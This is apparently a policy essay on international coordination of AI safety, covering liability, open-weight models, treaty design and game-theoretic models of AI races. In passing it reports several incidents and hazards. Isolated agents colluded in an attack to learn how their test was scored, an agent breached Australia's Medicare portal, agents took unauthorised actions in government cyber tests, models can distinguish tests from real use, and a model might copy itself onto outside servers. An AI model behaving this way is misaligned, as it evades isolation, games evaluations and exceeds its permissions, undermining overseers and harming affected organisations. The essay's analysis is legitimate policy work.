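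*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored.

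The companies on both sides of the Hugging Face breach were American, so one country's authorities could deal with both. But by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

### Misuse from abroad

Criminals and governments can also deliberately use AI against people in other countries. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have found state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. They also document AI-assisted fraud and blackmail, but say there is limited systematic data on how common these are.

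Suppose a fraudster in one country uses an American model to write scam messages to pensioners in Australia. Australian police can't arrest him, and his own government may not care enough to do so. In the Medicare case, Australia could at least identify a company to hold responsible for an unintended breach, but here the person who intended the harm is out of reach. The American company can close his account if it notices him, so safety rules in the United States would protect Australians too, as long as American developers control who uses their models.

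### Why open models limit national rules

A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model privately and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't close an account or recall the copies. A government can ban their use on its own territory but not elsewhere.

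Strict rules on closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, may therefore give only temporary protection. How long it lasts depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. That figure is a year old and measures general ability, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be quite different. But even nine months would be a short time for a legislature to act. Australia's bill will reach Parliament more than six months after the breach that prompted it, and will then still have to pass.

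One country can't prevent the spread of dangerous models by stopping its own developers from publishing weights. If developers in five countries can build a dangerous model and four governments forbid its release, a single release in the fifth makes it available everywhere. Knowledge also crosses borders through papers and engineers, which helps rivals catch up, though recipients still need compute and skill to use it.

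Open models let researchers examine a system without the developer's permission, and they protect small countries from depending on one foreign supplier. A country that wants these benefits may refuse to ban open models even if it accepts that the risk is real. Much national regulation also still works at home. For example, a health regulator can forbid hospitals to use an untested model, whether open or closed.

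### Who pays for the damage

If prevention fails, a victim may want compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a patient is injured, the patient has a fairly clear claim against the local company, but that company may be too small to pay. The law is unsettled on whether the American developer owes anything.

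To sue the developer, the patient must first find a court that will hear the case. The court must then decide which country's law applies. Courts often apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, but the developer may have trained the model in one country, while the local company ran it in a second and the patient used it in a third. If the developer has no assets in the country where the patient wins, the patient must ask a court in another country to enforce the judgment.

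Proving the claim may be harder still. The patient may have to show that the model was defective or the developer careless, and that this caused the injury, without seeing how the system produced its answer. Tran notes that some reforms and proposals would have courts presume a defect unless the company disproves it. The European Union has revised its product liability rules but never adopted a separate directive on AI liability. Small claims can never get started at all. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but did not proceed.

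The Medicare breach fits this system badly because no patient is known to have suffered a loss. The government's main costs were its investigation and repairs. Criminal offences that require intent are also hard to apply to a company that did not mean its agent to break in. The Australian review suggests considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer whose model causes harm that the developer did not take reasonable steps to stop.

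International law mostly deals with the duties of states and was built around physical damage. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal whose authority Canada had accepted held the country responsible for fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles that require states to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, but they cover only harm through "physical consequences", and governments have not turned them into a treaty. Such a rule might cover an AI agent that shut down a foreign power station, but almost certainly not one that read health statistics. Australia would also have trouble blaming the American government for a breach that OpenAI itself hadn't noticed.

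Tran sees a better approach in nuclear liability treaties, which make a plant's operator pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the mistake. Countries could make AI developers liable in the same way and set up a shared fund for claims that are more than a company can pay. This would be harder to apply to an open model, which may have thousands of users who have each altered it, than to a nuclear plant with one operator at a known address. Tran also asks why taxpayers should insure a private industry's risks, and doubts that states competing over AI will readily agree on binding rules.

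### Safety knowledge as a shared good

Openness also spreads knowledge that makes AI safer. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, is free to read, and its expert panel includes nominees from Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines, which could not easily produce such a survey alone. The UK's AI Security Institute helps run the report's secretariat. The panel's published list of countries includes China but not the United States, though many American researchers contributed to the report.

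Free-riding tends to leave such work underfunded, but a large country may still pay for some of it alone. Suppose a study costs 10 and is worth 12 to the United States. The United States funds it, and other countries benefit too. A second study also costs 10, but is worth 8 to the United States and 3 to each of four other countries. It is worth 20 to the five countries together, but none will pay for it alone. The unfunded study could well be the one that matters most outside the United States, such as a test of whether safeguards hold in Swahili.

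Shared evaluations also save money, because countries don't each have to test the same model. According to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, the British institute has documented OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests. Other governments can use that evidence without repeating the tests. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a flawed evaluation could mislead every country that relies on it.

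Early warnings are easy to send, but they can embarrass the sender. General warnings cause the least trouble. On 22 June 2026, a few days after the Medicare breach, Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). The advice was useful, but nobody in the Australian government yet knew about the breach. Specific warnings are more useful to other countries but harder to give. In September an official at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach without the agency's consent, even though the portal was already offline and agencies abroad might have had similar weaknesses.

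Badly designed penalties can discourage companies from reporting incidents. Suppose a company expects to pay 100 for an incident it reports, and the government has a 10% chance of discovering one it hides. Hiding the incident then costs 10 on average, so the company stays silent. An extra penalty for hiding it would have to exceed 900 to make reporting cheaper. If the government instead cuts the penalty for reported incidents to 20, an extra penalty of just over 100 is enough. The Australian review recommends exploring legal protections for those who report incidents and near misses, though Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement of its planned law did not address limits on how officials could use the information. Governments likewise have a reason to delay warning each other if they expect a warning to bring demands for compensation. That includes warnings sent through the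 AI-incident channel with China that the United States announced in September, as Axios reported.

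## Whether nations need one common course

Countries can warn each other about AI incidents without following a common course, meaning the same pace of AI development or the same rules for every country. A common course would require much more of them. Some countries want to move faster than others, often for good reasons. A country with an ageing population and too few nurses may want AI in its hospitals soon, while one with high unemployment may prefer to wait.

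The economist Wallace Oates studied a similar choice for regions within a single country in 1972. Regions that decide for themselves get the policies they want but ignore the effects on their neighbours. A central government that sets one policy for all of them can take those effects into account, but the policy won't suit every region. Oates concluded that regions should decide for themselves unless their policies affect one another or acting together saves money. He expected central policy to be uniform because local governments know local wishes and costs and a central agency probably doesn't, as Koethenbuerger (2007) explains in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*.

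### Two countries that prefer different speeds

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how this trade-off works between nations, where an agreement has to take the place of the central government. Let a country's pace be the number of new frontier AI systems it allows into general use each year. One country prefers a pace of 4 and the other prefers 8. Each loses the square of the gap between its actual and preferred pace, so a gap of 3 means a loss of 9. Each also loses *s* for every system the other country allows, because some of those systems cause accidents or help criminals abroad.

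If the countries act alone, they choose 4 and 8. The slower country loses 8*s* and the faster one loses 4*s*, for a total of 12*s*.

If they agree on a common pace *p*, their total loss is

(*p* − 4)² + (*p* − 8)² + 2*sp*

This is smallest when *p* is 6 − *s*/2, the midpoint between their preferred paces minus an allowance for the harm. The total loss is then 8 + 12*s* − *s*²/2, which is lower than 12*s* only if *s* is greater than 4. With weaker spillovers, a common pace adds more to the two countries' combined losses than it removes.

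A differentiated agreement, which sets different obligations for different countries, does better. A country that slows by *x* loses *x*² and saves the other country *sx*, so the net gain is largest when *x* is *s*/2. If each country slows by that amount from its own preferred pace, the total loss is 12*s* − *s*²/2. That beats acting alone whenever there is any harmful spillover, and it is always 8 less than the loss under a common pace. (Above *s* = 8 the formula breaks down, because the slower country's pace would fall below zero.)

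| Harm per foreign system (*s*) | Total loss, each acting alone | Total loss, best common pace | Total loss, differentiated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 30 | 22 |
| 4 | 48 | 48 | 40 |
| 6 | 72 | 62 | 54 |

When *s* is 6, the best common pace is 3, which is slower than either country wants. The slower country's loss falls from 48 to 19, but the faster country's rises from 24 to 43, so the faster country would refuse without compensation. A payment of between 19 and 29 from the slower country would leave both better off. Under the differentiated agreement, the slower country's pace is 1 and its loss falls to 39, while the faster country's pace is 5 and its loss falls to 15. Each gains 9 without any payment.

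The differentiated agreement's weakness is that it requires knowing what each country really wants. If the faster country claims to prefer a pace of 10, the formula lets it run at 7 instead of 5. Its loss falls from 15 to 7, while the slower country's rises to 51, which is worse than having no agreement. Koethenbuerger notes that regions that hide their preferences this way can lead a central government to treat them all alike. A country gains less by lying under a common pace, because the same false claim would raise that pace only from 3 to 4. Governments could instead measure each country's cut from its actual pace in some past year, though a country that expected this would have a reason to speed up first.

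Oates's rule needs a small correction when spillovers are beneficial. A country much keener on safety research than its neighbour may spend far more when it decides alone than it would under a common budget based on average enthusiasm, and the neighbour benefits from the work. Koethenbuerger shows that when spillovers are small and demand for such spending is elastic enough, a slight increase in spillovers can increase the advantage of separate decisions over a uniform policy. Strong enough spillovers still favour the common policy, which in his model remains better as they increase further.

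Climate agreements have tried giving countries different obligations. The UN climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" after developing countries objected that limits on emissions could hold back their growth. The Kyoto Protocol then applied this principle extensively. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) reports Barrett's criticism that the protocol applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries and gave more than 150 others an incentive to free-ride. In the two-country example, both sides slow down, and excusing one of them would make the agreement less valuable.

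### Which problems need everyone

The example assumes that a cut of 1 is equally useful whichever country makes it, which is wrong for some problems. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three ways separate efforts can combine. If three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the result is 16 when total effort counts, 2 when the smallest effort sets the result, and 9 when only the largest effort counts.

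Barrett's book applies the same distinction to international problems. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries, so it can succeed without Monaco's help. Polio eradication depends on the weakest contributor, because the virus can spread again from any country that still has it. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one country with the right missile.

Hirshleifer argues that countries have better incentives to contribute when a problem needs everyone's effort. In these weakest-link problems, the smallest effort sets the result for all. If ten countries each make an effort of 5 and one drops to 3, all of them get 3, including the one that cut back, so none can free-ride on the others. In best-shot problems, where only the largest effort counts, each country would rather wait for another to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation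 of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed that free-riding is lowest in weakest-link problems and highest in best-shot ones.

Good incentives are not enough if the weakest country cannot do more. The preface to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) suggests that the world may have eradicated smallpox only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. The World Health Organization led the campaign but had neither the means nor the authority to intervene in the war. In cases like this, the other countries would do better to send money and experts than to threaten penalties.

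Uncertainty also makes weakest-link problems harder. In the experiments in *All It Takes Is One* (2021), groups had to reach a target without knowing exactly how high it was. This uncertainty did the most damage when the lowest contribution counted, because nobody could make up for one cautious member. It had no effect on contributions when they were added together, but the evidence on this is mixed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed once people were unsure where the danger lay. Governments face the same kind of uncertainty with AI, since nobody knows exactly how capable an open model must be before it is too dangerous to publish. Non-binding pledges improved the groups' chances of reaching the target in *All It Takes Is One*, especially when the lowest contribution counted.

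In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) classify shared standards for safety assessment as a total-effort problem, basic monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI as a weakest-link problem, and breakthroughs such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as a best-shot problem. These categories can overlap. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that developers will move to countries with lax standards, which makes standards partly a weakest-link problem.

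The table applies the same test to some of the spillovers that matter most.

| Problem | What sets the result | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for safety research | Total effort | A few large funders |
| Reducing AI-assisted fraud | Total effort | Countries whose AI services criminals use most |
| Preventing the release of a dangerous open model | Weakest contributor | Every country able to build one |
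| Protecting a closed model's weights from theft | Weakest contributor | Every country that hosts a copy |
| Inventing a way to prove a system safe | Best single effort | One capable country that will share it |

None of these needs all the world's governments at once. Even a ban on releasing dangerous open models needs only the countries that could build them, and few can build models at the frontier. More countries will be able to build dangerous models as older capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, so an agreement among five governments might need twenty a few years later.

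The pace of AI development is harder to classify. If harm grows with the number of powerful systems in the world, the countries' total effort matters, as in the two-country example. If the main danger is the first system that people cannot control, the risk depends on the fastest developer, and a slowdown in Brazil or Norway would barely reduce it. In either case, only the few countries leading AI development have to slow down.

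Best-shot problems need the fewest countries to act, but the country that succeeds has to share its result. Blomquist and colleagues point out that sharing a better understanding of how a model works may also help a rival build a stronger one. Testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans are fairly safe to share. Research on making advanced systems follow human intentions is harder to separate from research that makes them more capable.

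*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a broader test. The criteria are whether an issue has cross-border effects, whether companies could escape the rules by moving, whether weak regulators in some countries endanger others, and whether systems have to work together. The report rates five areas as strong candidates for international coordination: oversight of companies that rent out compute, labels showing where content came from, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management. It finds lower or mixed benefits in data privacy, bias mitigation and the distribution of chips. The conclusion on chips seems doubtful if governments ever want to agree on a pace, since they would probably need to know who has the chips.

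### Letting one market set the rules

Countries might end up with similar rules without negotiating them. If a large market sets strict requirements, foreign companies may follow them everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to make than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect because European Union rules, such as those on privacy, have shaped what companies do elsewhere.

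A developer trains a frontier AI model once and sells it in many countries, so a safety test that European law requires before release can also protect users in Kenya. This is an example of the Brussels effect, in which EU rules shape products sold elsewhere. But the developer can also easily switch off a feature only for European customers, or launch later in Europe. Rules about particular uses of AI may therefore spread much less than rules about how developers build and test the underlying model.

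The EU's AI Act, which *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls the first legally binding international regulation of AI, applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. This suggests that the European market has some influence on American developers, though not equally on all of them. There is less evidence that the Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, influence companies abroad. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies abroad have little reason to adopt them before the EU enforces them.

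Even a strong Brussels effect would leave several spillovers unaddressed. The AI Act exempts military systems and most research and testing before a product goes on sale, so it would probably not have covered the unreleased OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. It is hard to enforce against a developer that publishes open weights and earns nothing in Europe. It doesn't control how fast the United States or China develops AI, and it doesn't help a Philippine call-centre worker who loses their job to an AI agent. People outside Europe also have no vote on the rules that affect them.

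### Several agreements instead of one

The International Task Force on Global Public Goods concluded that no single remedy suits every global problem. Governments have mostly acted on that view in environmental policy, which has hundreds of treaties and no world environment organisation. For AI, one agreement might cover incident reports, another the security of model weights, and a third the compute used for training. Each could have its own members and specialists. The United States and China could share warnings about runaway agents while still disagreeing about chips, and the others could survive if one agreement collapsed.

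Overlapping agreements also have drawbacks. The Task Force warns of friction between institutions, missed opportunities and misplaced priorities. An AI agent that steals a model's weights and uses them for fraud could fall under three agreements, each handled by a different office. Every extra negotiation also needs diplomats and technical staff. One of the Task Force's papers found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to take part in negotiations on global public goods or to carry out the resulting agreements. These countries could have even less influence over ten small AI agreements than over one large one.

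Many forums already exist. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that a UN advisory body found hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and principles but no comprehensive, representative global framework for putting AI policy into effect. A 2023 survey listed 47 proposals for international AI institutions.

The economists Osmani and Tol modelled whether splitting one pollution treaty into two helps, and they report on VoxEU that it depends on the number of countries involved. When there are many, each treaty attracts only a small group, and total pollution barely changes. When there are few, the first treaty leaves only a handful outside, and a large share of those may join the second, so most countries end up cooperating.

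Few countries are at the frontier of AI, which favours two or three separate agreements over a long wait for a universal one. But as with a US-led joint programme, an agreement that leaves out a rival may make that rival speed up. If the United States made an agreement with its allies and China made one with its partners, each could improve safety among its members without slowing the race between the two groups.

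Regional agreements work best for regional problems. Neighbouring countries could share a team that responds to AI-assisted attacks on their common electricity grid, or test whether models behave safely in languages that large developers neglect. They could also negotiate prices jointly with a foreign AI supplier. But they couldn't stop a developer outside the region from publishing a dangerous model, and they have little influence over how fast the most advanced AI develops.

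National or regional measures may still grow into international standards, as Blomquist and colleagues note happened in nuclear, aviation and food safety. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, led to safer American reactors before it contributed to rules elsewhere. But this route depends on accidents that are serious enough to prompt action and small enough to recover from.

### Preparing at home

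A government that cannot influence foreign developers can still prepare for their mistakes. It can replace old computer systems, make sure hospitals can work without AI, and decide in advance who may disconnect a compromised network.

Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies have concentrated on preventing harm and neglected coordinated responses when prevention fails, partly because organisations can free-ride on each other's spare capacity. Mengesha proposes a register of response plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model copying itself onto outside servers. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do and what would trigger it. The authority could then spot problems such as a hospital network and a power company relying on the same backup data centre. Parts of this system already exist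 in other fields. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency.

National preparation aims to protect a country from harm but does nothing about the harm its own developers cause abroad. It also leaves poor countries exposed, since they have the least money for backup systems, and their weak defences can give attackers a route into richer countries. Retraining can reduce the harm from losing jobs to foreign AI, but it doesn't restore the lost export revenue. No amount of national preparation helps against a danger that overwhelms every country's defences at once.

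### What uniform rules could cost

A common rule prevents countries from comparing alternatives. If one country licenses AI doctors, another allows them only under supervision and a third bans them, a fourth can look at the results before it decides. Countries will probably run too few of these experiments even without a common rule, because each can free-ride on the others' results, and a common rule would reduce the number further.

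Negotiation also takes time. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and the protocol took effect only in 2005. An AI treaty that defined dangerous models by the compute used to train them could be out of date before the last parliament approved it. Governments could let a technical committee update the compute threshold, but they would have to trust the committee.

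Countries that follow the same rule share its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. If every country relies on a safety test that misses a certain flaw 10% of the time, there is a 10% chance that the flaw gets through everywhere. If two countries use different tests whose errors are unrelated, and a model must pass both, the chance falls to 1%. But if passing either test is enough for a worldwide release, the chance rises to 19%, because a mistake in either test lets the flaw through. Different rules therefore protect people only when one country can keep out a model that another has approved, which it mostly can't do with open models.

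Perhaps the most serious objection is that a body able to set the world's pace would hold great power. Koethenbuerger points to research on central legislatures in which a bare majority forms and steers spending to its own regions. Requiring equal treatment of every region can limit this favouritism, an argument for uniformity that Oates didn't rely on. The safeguard is only partial, because powerful countries can shape a uniform rule before it applies to anyone. Blomquist and colleagues cite an account of the Paris climate talks in which powerful states pushed to weaken binding commitments that mattered most to smaller, more vulnerable states.

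The reply to these objections is that some harms cannot be undone. A country can end an experiment with AI doctors after a year, and most of the damage stays within its borders. Nobody can end the experiment of publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons, and other countries face the consequences whether or not they agreed to it. Mengesha adds that institutions for nuclear safety and public health learned to coordinate over decades of practice, and that AI may leave too little time to respond, and do too much damage, for governments to learn the same way.

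This reply is convincing for a short list of dangers, such as the release of weapons-related capabilities or the loss of control over a very capable system. Every country able to cause those harms should meet a common minimum standard, even though some will find it too strict. The argument doesn't justify requiring countries to share a policy on AI in schools or replace their call centres at the same speed. A transfer of power to an international body may also be hard to reverse. Governments could reduce that risk by making common rules expire after a few years unless they vote to renew them, but a country that wanted to race could wait for the expiry date.

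## Why states race and when restraint serves them

Suppose the United States builds an AI system that finds weaknesses in its own power grid so that engineers can fix them. The same system could probably find weaknesses in China's grid, and Chinese officials can't be sure that nobody will use it that way. They speed up their own programme, and American officials treat this as a reason to speed up theirs, although both governments may dislike the result. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which a state that tries to protect itself makes another less safe. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that the dilemma arises especially when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

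The spillover from one country's AI-driven changes harms other countries even when every AI system works as its owner intended, so safety testing won't prevent it. Whether a government is better off racing or holding back depends on how much winning is worth, how dangerous it is to rush, and what its rival does.

### A worked example

The following example is a simplification. It borrows from several published models but doesn't reproduce any of them.

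Two equally capable states each choose whether to race towards a very powerful AI system or to develop it carefully. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If either state races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *r* and harms each of them by *C*. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins with probability *q*.

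When both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and an average payoff of 1 − *W*/2. A lone racer gets (1 − *r*)(1 − *W*(1 − *q*)) − *rC*. Restraint is therefore the better answer to restraint when

*C* ≥ [(1 − *r*)(1 − *W*(1 − *q*)) − 1 + *W*/2] / *r*

Let *r* be 15% and *q* be 90%. If the winner takes everything, *C* has to be at least 1.77. Total defeat counts as 0 on this scale, so a catastrophe has to be nearly twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. If the loser still gets half of what the winner gets, the threshold falls to 0.38.

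The next table shows one state's average payoff for two values of *C* when the winner takes everything.

| What the state does | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Races alone | 0.615 | 0.015 |
| Holds back while its rival races | −0.065 | −0.665 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 0.275 | −0.325 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, which makes it an assurance game.

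But if the rival races, racing yields a payoff 0.34 higher than holding back in both columns. One racer already creates the full risk, so holding back makes a state's own defeat more likely without making a catastrophe less likely. *C* therefore drops out of the calculation, and mutual racing stays stable however terrible the catastrophe would be.

A greater fear of catastrophe reduces the trust a state needs in its rival. When *C* is 2, holding back is the better choice only if the state is at least 91% sure that its rival will hold back too. That threshold falls to 41% when *C* is 5 and 22% when *C* is 10.

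### Four situations

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model of a race to superintelligence. Its four variables are the gap in capability between the two states, the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and technological uncertainty. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

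In the worked example, a state that pauses runs no risk of catastrophe, and one that races and wins runs a 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base this number on expert surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction tend to be about 5%, but in one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. The 15% is a judgement that fits these answers, and nobody has measured the real risk. A risk of 5% would raise the example's threshold for *C* from 1.77 to 7.1, and a risk of 30% would lower it to 0.43.

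Unlike in the worked example, only the winner's caution affects the risk of catastrophe. If a careful state wins, there is no catastrophe, even if its rival was racing. Pausing unilaterally therefore reduces the risk, and a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause whatever its rival does.

The table below applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty. Each column heading is the paper's name for an outcome, and each entry is the range of *C* that leads to that outcome.

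| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race (Preemption) | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 60% | below 2.1 | 2.1 to 6.9 | never | above 6.9 |
| 80% | below 2.9 | never | 2.9 to 3.1 | above 3.1 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

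Roussel and colleagues conclude that states race most when they are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to change who wins. Their formulas suggest a small correction, because the range in which both states are bound to race is widest when one has a moderate lead. A laggard with a 20% chance of winning can raise it to 53% by racing while the leader pauses, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore this. A leader with a 95% chance of winning can ignore it and pauses however bad a catastrophe would be.

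A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. For evenly matched states, cutting the advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the point at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. The uncertainty variable measures how much luck decides the race, and the more luck matters, the less a state gains by rushing. Roussel and colleagues describe the variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas.

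A desperate laggard may also be less likely than the table suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technology, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't deploy such technology unless the laggard catches up with the leader. The table assumes complete hostility, since the loser gets nothing.

### Why the models disagree

Modelling of AI races goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which studied teams that neglect safety to finish first. It found that more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. According to Roussel and colleagues, the 2013 model didn't let the cost of a catastrophe exceed the value of winning. That limit matters greatly because, in the worked example, a winner-takes-all race is always a prisoner's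 dilemma if *C* can't rise above 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. But information can also increase the risk, presumably when it shows that they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, which fits Roussel and colleagues' findings about luck.

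Information about a rival's capabilities might intensify a race, but evidence that the rival is holding back still helps in an assurance game, where each country prefers restraint as long as the others show it. An inspector could therefore calm a race by reporting only that a country is keeping an agreement, but might make it worse by also revealing how close that country is to the leader.

*The Manhattan Trap* bases its case for the assurance game on assumptions that supporters of racing share: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care most about survival. If so, rivals would steal the leader's research and keep pace, or have a reason to attack its data centres if they couldn't. A system able to defeat every army would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody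 built one.

The argument depends on what happens when states hold back. In the worked example and in Roussel and colleagues' model, one state still wins, so restraint leaves each equally capable state with an even chance of defeat. In *The Manhattan Trap*, nobody builds superintelligence and every state keeps its present security. Suppose that a catastrophe is exactly as bad as defeat, that a state building alone is sure to finish first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 15%. Holding back is then the better response to a rival's restraint only if a state values its present security at least 85% as much as victory. A government that mainly wants to survive may well value it that highly, but one that wants to dominate its rivals won't. The paper's claim that any non-negligible danger makes both sides prefer restraint therefore assumes that both governments mainly want to survive.

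The case for restraint is easier to make if a catastrophe would be worse than defeat. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, also assumes that nobody builds under an agreement. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, then once the risk of catastrophe passes 10%, a state whose rival holds back does better to hold back too than to build alone. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a state that builds alone doesn't lose.

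The post quotes an argument for racing from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued in 2024 that an agreement would be very unstable because either side could easily break out of it and reach superintelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that restraint doesn't require complete trust. In its illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back is then worthwhile if the rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. But that threshold is low because the paper sets the value of mutual restraint so high.

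### Races that last for years

Abraham and colleagues study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can continue for many rounds. In the one-round version, each country develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety, and a single accelerating country creates the full shared cost *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

*A* and *B* are the values of finishing first and second, and *x* is the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.1, a country does better by accelerating unless the shared cost is above 3.2.

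In the longer version, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. They can agree to develop carefully unless one of them accelerates, after which both will accelerate in every round. Suppose the shared cost is only 1, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each country earns 1 a round if both are careful and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth about 4.3 more than breaking it. If the chance is 50%, breaking it is worth 0.6 more.

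An agreement that works for years could therefore fail just as AGI gets close. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, adds risks that accumulate along the way and suggests that they could create conditions for cooperation.

The threat to retaliate also works only if countries notice a breach. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models companies, finds that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that the others will give up first.

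### Would victory be decisive?

In all these models, racing is more attractive when winning matters more, so the case for racing depends partly on how much winning would matter. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that the first country with AGI could dominate the rest. A one-step lead may not be decisive, even if a fifteen-step lead would be. Military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed slowly, so a better AI system doesn't quickly produce a stronger army.

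A large lead may also be hard to keep. Catching up tends to be easier than advancing the frontier, partly because followers can train their own systems on a leading model's answers. They can also steal the model. The paper puts AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would stop the most capable states. That estimate dates from 2025, and AI could help companies improve their defences.

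The main counterargument is that AI systems may soon do much of the research that produces better AI systems. A small lead could then become a huge one within months. *Against racing to AGI* replies that progress this fast would increase the chance of losing control, in which case nobody would win. This is reasonable, but it doesn't give a government that believes it can keep control a reason to hold back.

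The paper's payoffs support restraint less than it claims. After taking these doubts into account, it gives a lone racer 3 and the lone racer's rival 0. Mutual restraint gives each side 3, and mutual racing gives each side 1. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a state never does worse by racing and does better if its rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. Restraint can be the better choice only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, as in the worked example when *C* is 5.

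The paper's stronger argument, which its tables leave out, is that governments watch each other, so one that announces a race may convince its rival that it has to race too. In 2025 the paper found little evidence that China was racing to AGI and warned that the United States could cause the race it feared.

### Who decides and what they believe

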